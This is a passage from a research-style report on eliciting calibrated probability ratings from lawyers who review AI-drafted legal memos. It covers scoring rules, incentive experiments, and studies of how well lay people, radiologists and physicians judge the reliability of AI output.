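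Mapping ratings to probabilities can't recover distinctions that reviewers had no way to record. When 90% of claims are right, many of the useful distinctions are between probabilities of 90% and 99%, but half of all claims got the same rating on the five-point scale. A form with buttons for 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90, 95, 98 and 99% lets reviewers make finer distinctions between high probabilities and is almost as quick to use.

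### Proper scoring rules

The firm needs a formula, called a scoring rule, to score the reviewer's probability. A scoring rule is proper if reviewers get their best expected score, judged by their own beliefs, when they report the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if reporting any other probability gives a worse expected score.

The Brier rule is strictly proper. Suppose a reviewer believes that a claim is correct with probability $p$ but states $q$. The loss is $(1-q)^2$ if the claim is correct and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the reviewer expects to lose

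$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$. The first term is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the reviewer minimizes expected loss by reporting honestly.

Absolute error looks like an equally fair measure, but it rewards exaggeration. The expected loss is then $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, or $p + q(1-2p)$. This is a straight line in $q$, and it slopes downwards whenever $p$ is above one half. The best statement is therefore 1.0 for any claim that the reviewer thinks is more likely right than wrong. For a reviewer who believes 0.8, the expected losses are:

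| Reviewer states | Brier rule | Absolute error | Log rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Infinite |

The log rule is also strictly proper. Carvalho (2015) proves this in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* by setting the derivative of the expected score to zero. This gives $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which holds only when $q = p$.

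The log rule's heavier penalties matter most near certainty, where professionals place many of their ratings. If a reviewer believes a claim is 99% likely to be true but states 100%, the expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0001, too little to notice. Under the log rule, stating even 99.9% raises the expected loss from 0.056 to 0.070. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the loss is 6.91, about the same as the total for 66 correct claims rated 90%. A firm that uses the log rule should cap the ratings its form accepts, for example at 99%.

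The Brier rule also penalizes moderate dishonesty only slightly. A reviewer who believes the probability is 0.8 but states 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.17 instead of 0.16, and a small incentive to misreport can outweigh that difference.

### Reviewers who dislike risk

Under a proper scoring rule, reviewers expect to earn the most points by reporting the probability they believe. But if the firm converts points into money, a reviewer may also care how much the payment varies. Suppose the firm pays $100 × (1 − Brier loss) on a claim. A reviewer who believes the claim has a 0.8 probability of being correct and reports 0.8 will receive $96 if it is correct and $36 if it is wrong. Reporting 0.74 narrows the gap to about $93 and $45, which a cautious person might prefer even though the expected payment is slightly lower.

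If the reviewer values the bonus by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, the best probability to state is 0.74. A reviewer whose belief is 0.95 would state 0.895, so the firm would see about twice the chance of error that the reviewer has in mind. Carvalho cites work from 1970 which found that risk-averse people shift their stated probabilities towards equal values, while risk-seeking people shift theirs towards the extremes. The distortion should be small when the bonus is small, because people value small sums almost in proportion to their amount.

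An analyst who knew exactly how a reviewer valued money could adjust the rule to compensate. Carvalho shows that this still isn't enough if the reviewer also gives probabilities the wrong weight when choosing between gambles. In many experiments, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. One formula for the weight is

$$W(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\left(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

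where a $\gamma$ of 1 means no distortion. With an illustrative $\gamma$ of 0.7, a reviewer who believes 0.8 would state 0.68 even under the adjusted rule, and one who believes 0.95 would state 0.86.

In 2009 Offerman and co-authors proposed measuring the distortion and then correcting for it. The reviewer first states probabilities, under the same payment rule, for events whose chances are known, such as a draw from an urn. If the reviewer states 0.74 for a draw with an 80% chance, the firm treats a later 0.74 as 0.80. The method can't correct overconfidence about case law, because an overconfident lawyer may still state the chances of an urn draw correctly. A firm with several hundred labelled claims per reviewer would do better to map ratings directly to observed accuracy, which corrects both the distortion and the overconfidence.

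### Paying in lottery chances

Another solution is to leave the size of the prize alone and let the rating change the chance of winning it. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, pay a fixed prize if the loss is smaller than a random number and a smaller prize otherwise. With the Brier loss, a random number between 0 and 1, and nothing as the smaller prize, the chance of winning is one minus the loss. For a reviewer who believes 0.8, the chances are:

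| Reviewer states | If the claim is correct | If it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The binarized rule has only two possible payments, so anyone who prefers the larger one should want the highest overall chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. The rule also performed better in early tests than the ordinary quadratic rule (the Brier rule paid in money), and economists soon preferred it.

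The argument assumes that people look at the last column. In practice they see the two middle columns and have to combine them, and stating 0.5 gives a 75% chance whatever happens.

### Explaining the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a question whose right answer they knew. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a computer would pick a red or a blue urn, and showed them the chance of red on a screen, for example 8 in 10. The students then had to report that chance, with $8 at stake, and could answer honestly by repeating the number on the screen.

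Everyone learned that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. The five groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payment. A false report is any answer other than the stated chance, and the last two columns cover chances of 20, 30, 70 and 80%:

| What students learned about payment | False reports, all chances | False reports, uneven chances | Moved towards 50% |
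|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the procedure, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Chance earned, shown after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| The same group: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

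The full explanation nearly doubled the rate of false reports. In the group that received it, false reports were off by about 17 points on average. Only 15% of that group reported honestly in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who learned nothing more.

The task and the prize were the same in every group, so confusion about urns can't explain the difference between the first and fourth rows. The calculator helped, which suggests that some people had difficulty combining two chances. Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false reports at uneven chances to that arithmetic and 37% to other features of the incentives. The rest also occurred without figures. Measured risk aversion didn't predict who misreported.

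Their account of a growing bias towards the middle in the group that learned from feedback is less convincing, because most of the extra false reports went the other way. Reports between the true chance and the nearer end of the scale rose from 15.4% to 27.5%, while those towards 50% rose only from 3.1% to 8.7%. Feedback about winnings clearly made the reports worse, but in this group it didn't mainly make them more cautious.

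In another test, which didn't mention beliefs, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the pairs of lottery tickets that the rule produces and told them there was a 20% or 30% chance that the red ticket would count. Most didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. With a 20% chance of red, about half chose a more balanced pair. This suggests that the payments themselves draw people toward the middle.

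A replication of a study on competition is more relevant to reviewing legal citations than the urn experiments are, because it measured real beliefs that participants held about their own performance. Participants added numbers under time pressure and then stated how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When they were not given figures on the incentives, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. When they were given the figures, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A firm comparing two groups of reviewers could likewise miss a real difference in confidence if its payment scheme pushed everyone's answers toward the middle of the scale.

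The urn experiment provides limited evidence about professional review because its probabilities stopped at 80%, while many claims in a memo deserve 95% or more. Reviewers may be more tempted to understate their confidence at these higher probabilities. A reviewer who believes a claim is 99% likely to be correct but states 89% lowers their chance of winning by about one percentage point if the claim is correct and raises it by 19 points if it is wrong. The firm would then see an 11% chance of error where the reviewer sees 1%.

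### Replies and simpler designs

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the middle. Their result rules out some mistakes in the original analysis but doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way.

Other methods have the same problem. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic rule online, and explaining it raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% when the chances were uneven. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found more false reports when participants were told the incentives of a third method, BDM (named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak). Participants spent the same time on the task either way, and Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review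 by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), concludes that the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

The evidence on whether to pay people at all is mixed. Older studies that Danz and colleagues cite found that paid methods gave better data than unpaid questions. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several paid methods with simple unpaid introspection online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, reports that the paid methods' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

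BDM may work better as a list of plain choices, as Healy recommends in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice*. In each row, the reviewer chooses between winning a prize if the claim is correct and winning the same prize with a stated chance, such as 70%. A reviewer who thinks the claim is 80% likely to be correct should bet on the claim in every row below 80% and take the stated chance in every row above it. The firm then draws one row at random and pays according to the choice made there. Reviewers can judge each row alone, so they don't have to combine probabilities. However, if the list runs from 0 to 100%, switching to the stated chance ten points too early lowers the overall chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

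In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct a scoring rule and prove that it keeps misreports as small as the designer wishes, provided risk aversion stays below a known limit. The proof doesn't cover people who misunderstand the payments, and misunderstanding seems to be the larger problem in these experiments.

Danz and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to ask a coarser question with a clearer reward. If the firm looks up every claim below 95%, it may only need to know which side of 95% the reviewer is on. It could offer a single row of Healy's list, a choice between winning the prize if the claim is correct and winning it with a 95% chance. A reviewer who believes 0.85 but bets on the claim lowers their chance of winning by ten percentage points, compared with one point for stating 0.95 instead of 0.85 under the binarized rule. But the firm couldn't use the answers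 to rank the doubtful claims, because a reviewer would answer the same way at 0.50 as at 0.90.

### Points that reviewers can understand

Greenberg's app uses points to train users rather than to pay them. Users should be able to see at once whether an answer was good, but the standard scoring rules don't make this clear. A perfect Brier score is zero, and worse scores are higher. One common version of the quadratic rule gives positive points to a user who put only 30% on the right answer. The log rule can deduct so many points for one mistake that a beginner never recovers, and Greenberg suspects this makes people afraid to state high confidence.

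His solution takes a proper rule, subtracts the score for a pure guess, and rescales the result so that the best possible answer earns 10 points. For a question with two possible answers, the user picks one and states a confidence $q$ from 50% to 99%. Based on the log rule, the points are

$$10 \times \frac{\ln(q/0.5)}{\ln(0.99/0.5)} \;\text{ if right}, \qquad 10 \times \frac{\ln((1-q)/0.5)}{\ln(0.99/0.5)} \;\text{ if wrong}$$

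Under Greenberg's rule, the score is never negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one, and a 50% guess scores zero. For right-or-wrong questions, the rule is proper for any belief within the permitted range. Greenberg is willing to give up propriety for clarity, but he does so only for questions where the user states a range for a number, such as a date or a population.

These points need changing before a law firm can use them. In the app, 50% means that the user knows nothing. When 90% of claims are right, a reviewer can state 90% for every claim without reading any and earn an average of 5.4 points. The firm could subtract the log score for the base rate instead. The right-hand columns show the result, with ten points per unit of log score:

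| Rating that the claim is correct | Greenberg's points: claim correct | Claim wrong | Points against a 90% base rate: claim correct | Claim wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +10.0 | −57.3 | +1.0 | −23.0 |
| 95% | +9.4 | −33.7 | +0.5 | −6.9 |
| 90% | +8.6 | −23.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +4.9 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +11.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −5.9 | +16.1 |

The adapted version is still proper, because it subtracts an amount that the reviewer can't influence. Reviewers now gain points by moving away from 90% in the right direction, and a justified warning earns far more than routine approval. But a reviewer who gives a correct claim 70% loses points, which new users may find odd.

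Greenberg bases his preferences on user testing and does not compare how fast people learn under different rules. The Pittsburgh results are also a reason for caution, because students who saw what their answers had earned became less honest. That study used a lottery for money, and points without money may not have the same effect. Even so, a firm could show the outcome and the reviewer's own calibration table before the points on the feedback page.

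### Pay, feedback and team scores

For most firms, private feedback is a better start than a bonus. The evidence for paying reviewers is mixed, and reviewers would lose little by misreporting their beliefs at the sums a firm would plausibly pay. With an $8 prize under the binarized rule, a reviewer who believes the probability is 0.8 but states 0.7 loses eight cents on average.

If a firm does pay, it should say truthfully that honest ratings give the best chance of winning and describe the procedure in words. Students who got such a description misreported about as rarely as those who got none. In one version, which needs no formula, the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reviewer wins if the claim is correct and the rating is above the smaller number, or if the claim is wrong and the rating is below the larger one. The chances of winning are the same as in the table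 for the binarized rule. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the details altogether, and employees would have more reason than students to object. The firm can give the exact figures to anyone who asks; in the experiment, only one of 60 students asked.

The Brier rule is proper when reviewers want to minimize their own expected loss, but a prize for the best reviewer would give them a reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose two reviewers both believe that a claim has a 0.8 chance of being correct, and the lower Brier loss wins. If both state 0.8, they tie and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one states 0.81 instead, that reviewer wins whenever the claim is correct, which raises their chance of winning to 80%.

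Reputation can have a similar effect without any prize. Carvalho cites a study of the US central bank's policy committee in which governors kept their forecasts close to the previous consensus, while the other members moved far from it. The study concluded that both groups were behaving strategically. This is a reason to hide individual ratings and scores from colleagues, at least until everyone has submitted.

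Team scores avoid the contest between reviewers but weaken the incentive to report honestly. If ten reviewers share a bonus based on their average loss, honesty is still best for each of them, but a misreport reduces each reviewer's bonus by only a tenth as much as it would under individual scoring. Individual scores also show who needs help, which a team score doesn't. But because the Brier loss depends on the base rate, comparing reviewers fairly requires scoring them on the same claims, or at least using a separate base rate for each kind of memo.

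### When the reviewer can change the answer

Proper scoring theory assumes that the forecaster has no stake in the event and can't affect it, but reviewers usually can affect it because their job includes correcting and rejecting claims.

Suppose a lawyer gives a citation a 0.30 chance of being correct, then looks up the case and replaces the citation with the right one. If the firm scores ratings against the finished memo, the claim counts as correct and the lawyer's Brier loss is 0.49. If the lawyer had left the citation alone, the expected loss would have been 0.21, so fixing the memo worsens the lawyer's score. Changing the rating to 1.0 after the correction would reduce the loss to zero, but the firm would learn nothing about the model's draft.

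Reviewers can also improve their scores by rejecting claims. If the firm counts every rejected claim as wrong, a reviewer can rate a claim 0, reject it and get a perfect score even if the claim was right. If the firm leaves rejected claims out, a reviewer can improve their average by rejecting the hard ones, since a claim rated 0.50 always receives a penalty of 0.25.

The firm can close these loopholes by saving the model's original text and the reviewer's rating before the reviewer edits anything or sees the model's own score. Someone else should then label the original text, and the sample should include claims that the reviewer corrected or rejected. If the firm also wants to know how reliable the corrected memo is, it should ask the reviewer a second question about the memo and score that answer separately.

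A rating can also create work for the person who gives it. If any rating below 95% requires a six-minute lookup, a reviewer who believes a claim is 90% likely to be right has a reason to say 95%. With a $1 prize per claim under the binarized rule, this exaggeration lowers the reviewer's average winnings by a quarter of a cent and saves them six minutes. No reasonable bonus would outweigh the time saved. The firm can assign the lookups to a different lawyer, or count them as paid time that doesn't add to the reviewer's workload.

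## How accurately people judge the reliability of AI output

A good scoring rule encourages reviewers to report what they believe, but their beliefs can still be wrong. People without calibration training do little better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when they see only its explanation. Physicians who could read the cited sources seem to have done better, but some gave up a correct answer when a wrong one came with a convincing citation.

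### Beliefs about the AI and about oneself

A lawyer who disagrees with a model has to consider how often each is right on such points. The lawyer is calibrated about the AI if their confidence in its output matches its accuracy, and calibrated about themselves if their confidence in their own answers matches their own accuracy. Testing reliability ratings against checked claims measures only calibration about the AI.

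Suppose the question is whether a filing deadline has passed. The lawyer is right on such questions 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the lawyer is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = 0.37$$

The lawyer should therefore accept the model's answer unless there is time to look it up. A mistaken belief about either accuracy can reverse that decision:

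| Lawyer's belief about own accuracy | Lawyer's belief about the model's accuracy | Lawyer's estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | 80% (true) | 37% |
| 90% | 80% (true) | 69% |
| 70% (true) | 60% | 61% |

In the last two rows, the lawyer wrongly overrules the model. A record of the lawyer's unaided answers would correct the overconfidence in the second row, and a record of the model's checked claims would correct the distrust in the third.

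### Rating an answer from its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 US adults online. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

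The participants never saw the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen letter, and for trivia it was P(True). Each cell below gives the ECE first and then the AUROC:

| Model | Model's confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.15, 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.65 |
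| GPT-4o mini | 0.14, 0.78 | 0.17, 0.59 | 0.11, 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between people and the model the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. With ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was large for all three models. The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions, mainly because people overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct, but only about 0.02 for trivia.

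The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence levels were spread fairly evenly, which left out many easy ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger trivia sample but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer that 85% rating would have had an ECE of 0.22, worse than the participants' 0.17.

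The weak discrimination is harder to attribute to how the questions were selected. The selection made the questions harder to tell apart, but the model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.78 on the same trivia questions. However, the printed AUROC formula gives no credit for ties. If the researchers' software followed that formula exactly, the results would understate the performance of people who often repeated the same round numbers.

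An AUROC of 0.60 would be of little use to the law firm. If ratings for right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, checking the 100 lowest-rated of its 1,000 claims would find about 17 of the 100 errors. Checking 100 claims at random would find about 10, and checking the 100 lowest-rated would find about 32 if the AUROC were 0.75.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short one and nine for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People gave longer explanations higher ratings, although the answer was the same. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the bare statement, so the extra text made people more confident without helping them find errors. A firm can check for this bias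 by comparing its reviewers' ratings of long and short passages that proved equally accurate.

The explanations also varied in how sure they sounded, from "I am not sure" through "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". People's ratings followed these phrases closely. To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match only if the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, and "sure" only if it was above 0.75.

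The last column of the table comes from this selection. Nobody has yet shown matched explanations to new participants in these experiments. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings, which makes the result look somewhat too good. For GPT-3.5, the ECE averaged 0.20 and the AUROC 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with ordinary explanations.

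Matched wording helped because it conveyed the model's confidence to readers, so it can't help much if that confidence is uninformative. It also didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across both experiments with GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. When participants rejected a model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer they rejected. Suspecting an error helps reviewers only if they know the right answer or can look it up.

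### Knowing how good one is

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, examined how accurately people judge their own ability. They asked 732 adults online to state the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Half of the people pictured were over 21. Of the participants, 493 saw an image-recognition system's estimate with half of the photographs, and the other 239 never saw one.

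The researchers used the binarized scoring rule for bonuses and, following Danz and colleagues, gave participants few details about it.

They measured ability as a person's accuracy without help, counting any answer above 50% as "over 21". Confidence was the probability given to the likelier answer, so both 20% and 80% counted as 80% confident. Calibration was then

$$C = -\,\lvert\,\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\rvert$$

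For example, a person who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time has a calibration of −15 points. The best possible value is 0. The measure compares only averages, so overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. The main findings held when the researchers used a different measure of calibration.

The system's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The gain depended on both ability and calibration. These figures, in percentage points, come from the researchers' regression, with "low" and "high" meaning one standard deviation below and above the average:

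| | Low calibration about oneself | High calibration about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Ability mattered more than calibration, since even poorly calibrated people with low ability gained more from the system than well-calibrated people with high ability. Among people of equal ability, those who knew how good they were gained more. Calibration made no clear difference to people who worked without the system, which suggests that it helps people decide when to take advice. Overconfident people lost out mainly by rejecting the system's advice when it was right, and underconfident people mainly by following it when it was wrong.

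Most participants were overconfident. Among people working alone, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points, and the system was more accurate than about 94% of them. Even with its help, 68% of participants did worse than if they had copied its answers.

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how far calibration could narrow the gap between stronger and weaker performers. The difference in accuracy between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without the system, 3.9 with it, and 2.3 in a simulation where everyone was also perfectly calibrated. The simulation assumes that improving people's calibration would have the same effect as natural differences in calibration between them. The researchers assigned the system's help at random but couldn't assign calibration, and careful people may be both better calibrated and better at using advice.

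The experimenters told participants that the AI was better than the average person, worse than the best, and calibrated. This gave participants a fair idea of the AI's reliability, which a lawyer reviewing memos from a new model may not have. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, suggests that people give a system's advice more weight when they believe it is more accurate. A lawyer who judges their own ability accurately could therefore still rely on a model too much or too little because they are wrong about its accuracy.

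### The test with radiologists

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) checked whether the findings applied to radiologists reading chest X-rays. Martin, who co-authored the photograph study, used public data from an earlier experiment in which the radiologists worked with and without AI predictions. The paper's first version, from June 2026, covered 68 radiologists and reported that the original results replicated.

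The revised version of Martin's paper covers all 227 radiologists in the data, and its results are more mixed. The table shows how the gain from AI, in percentage points, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if the trait and the gain were unrelated.

| Analysis | Accuracy without AI | Calibration about oneself |
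|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both together | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |

The joint result replicated. At equal accuracy, better-calibrated radiologists gained more, and at equal calibration, less accurate radiologists gained more. Neither trait alone was a statistically significant predictor, whereas in the photograph study low ability alone predicted a larger gain.

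The rows differ because the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated; the coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two traits. High accuracy goes with a smaller gain and good calibration with a larger one, so these associations partly or wholly cancel when each trait is analyzed separately. Traits that overlap this much are hard to separate, and the result is somewhat fragile. In nine of Martin's 15 alternative analyses, the result for calibration or overconfidence was not significant at the 5% level, though it always pointed in the expected direction. Some of these analyses used far fewer radiologists, but one used all of them and replaced the average confidence gap with ECE.

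The large average gain did not replicate. AI raised the radiologists' accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five expert radiologists, who could be wrong. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and so could see the data before choosing the method.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the original experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and the AI both react to the same faint shadow, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Better self-knowledge alone wouldn't fix these mistakes, which mostly concern how radiologists understood the AI's predictions and combined them with their own information.

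### Physicians and convincing citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries with a language model. All but three had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

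For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives the passages it finds to a language model, here Llama 4 Scout. After marking whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, the physician could change their own answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

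Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where CORA's advice could have made a difference:

| Situation | Desired response | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

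Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Lawyers face the same danger when a real case is on the right topic but doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

Few cases involved wrong advice, so the 95% intervals for resistance are wide, at 17% to 53% with a supporting citation and 79% to 100% without one. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The cause is less clear, because physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already persuaded by the answer might have found its citation more convincing. Settling this would take an experiment that assigns good and bad citations at random.

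Physicians had reason to trust answers that seemed well supported. In the 144 supported cases in the table, CORA was right in 121 (84%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 101 (70%). In the 75 cases without apparent support, CORA was right in 50 and the physicians in 40. The physicians rejected 92% of CORA's wrong answers in these cases, but they also rejected 33 of its correct ones. If accuracy on these questions were all that mattered, the physicians should have followed CORA more often.

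Blind agreement still isn't a sensible policy for a clinic, because physicians who always agreed would catch none of CORA's errors, and some of those errors could be much more harmful than others. The study measured how physicians used the advice. It didn't ask them for probabilities, so it can't show whether a physician who was 80% sure was right 80% of the time.

### Professionals and current models

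Professionals don't consistently share lay people's overconfidence in AI. The lay participants overrated answers to multiple-choice questions, while the radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and the physicians rejected much correct advice. Professionals have their own knowledge to rely on, and the systems in their studies were usually more accurate than the models in the lay experiment. A firm therefore can't assume that its reviewers trust a model too much.

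Professionals may be better than lay people at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated whether the citations supported each of 192 answers from CORA. When at least two physicians judged that they did, 92.9% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.8% of the rest. Treating that majority vote as a confidence score gives an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for lay people reading ordinary explanations. But the physicians also had source passages and their votes were pooled, so expertise may explain only part of the difference.

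Steyvers and colleagues compared participants by how well they expected to do on each topic. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half the questions right had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This shows that feeling knowledgeable about a topic isn't enough to judge AI answers well, but it doesn't show how real experts would perform.

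None of these studies includes a comparable test of how length and matched wording affect professionals, but the physicians' response to citations suggests that presentation affects experts too. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased lay people's trust.

There is some evidence that professionals' confidence in their own judgments can match their accuracy, though the effect on radiologists was small. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists supported by a model were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Eight of the 11 were in the best group for calibration, up from two. The result is encouraging, but it comes from very few people and measures their confidence in assisted decisions, not their knowledge of how well they work alone.

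Lay people who overestimated the accuracy of older models could underestimate that of newer ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the questions that Steyvers and colleagues selected, and the ECE implies that people's average rating was at most about 81%. If people gave the same ratings to the law firm's claims, of which 90% are correct, they would be underconfident. But people may have raised their expectations since then, so they could be either overconfident or underconfident.

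The models' own confidence also needs testing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. Wording that matches an inflated confidence score would lead reviewers to overestimate the output's reliability.

None of the main studies tested people with a language model released in 2026, and newer models may make fewer but less noticeable mistakes. On the 2,207 dermatology questions from which Chanda and colleagues drew their sample, GPT-5 with CORA's search was right 93% of the time. A physician answering 16 such questions would see about one wrong answer from the model. Repeating the test of resistance with the same number of useful cases would take roughly 80 physicians, and more if GPT-5's errors are on questions that physicians also get wrong.

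## Training reviewers, measuring them and pooling their ratings

Few people in those experiments would ever have learned how often they are right when they feel 95% sure. Weather forecasters make hundreds of forecasts a year and see the outcome of each within a day or two, and their probabilities are unusually well calibrated. A firm can give its reviewers similar practice by having them rate many claims of one kind and promptly telling them which claims were correct.

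### Rain and pneumonia

The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), 14 forecasters in St. Louis made 771 sets of forecasts over one winter. On average, they gave a typical point in the area a 23% chance of rain in a 12-hour period, and it rained there 23% of the time.

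Physicians did much worse with pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' chances of having it. Popular accounts, apparently of the same study, give different figures. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* reports that 20% of patients had pneumonia when physicians were 88% confident, while The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a book that gives 15% at 90% confidence.

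The physicians still responded sensibly to symptoms and seemed to use base rates correctly. They resembled the imaginary forecaster C from the start of this report, whose numbers were wrong but separated wet days from dry ones.

Feedback is the usual explanation for the difference. A weather forecaster can check the next day whether it rained, but a physician may never learn what happened to a patient. *Bold and Wrong*, published by the US malpractice insurer CRICO, makes the same contrast between clinicians and weather forecasters. The feedback that physicians do get is also selective. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they already thought likely to have pneumonia, so they probably learned less about the others. Similarly, a lawyer who looks up only suspicious citations never learns how many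 of the citations approved without checking were wrong.

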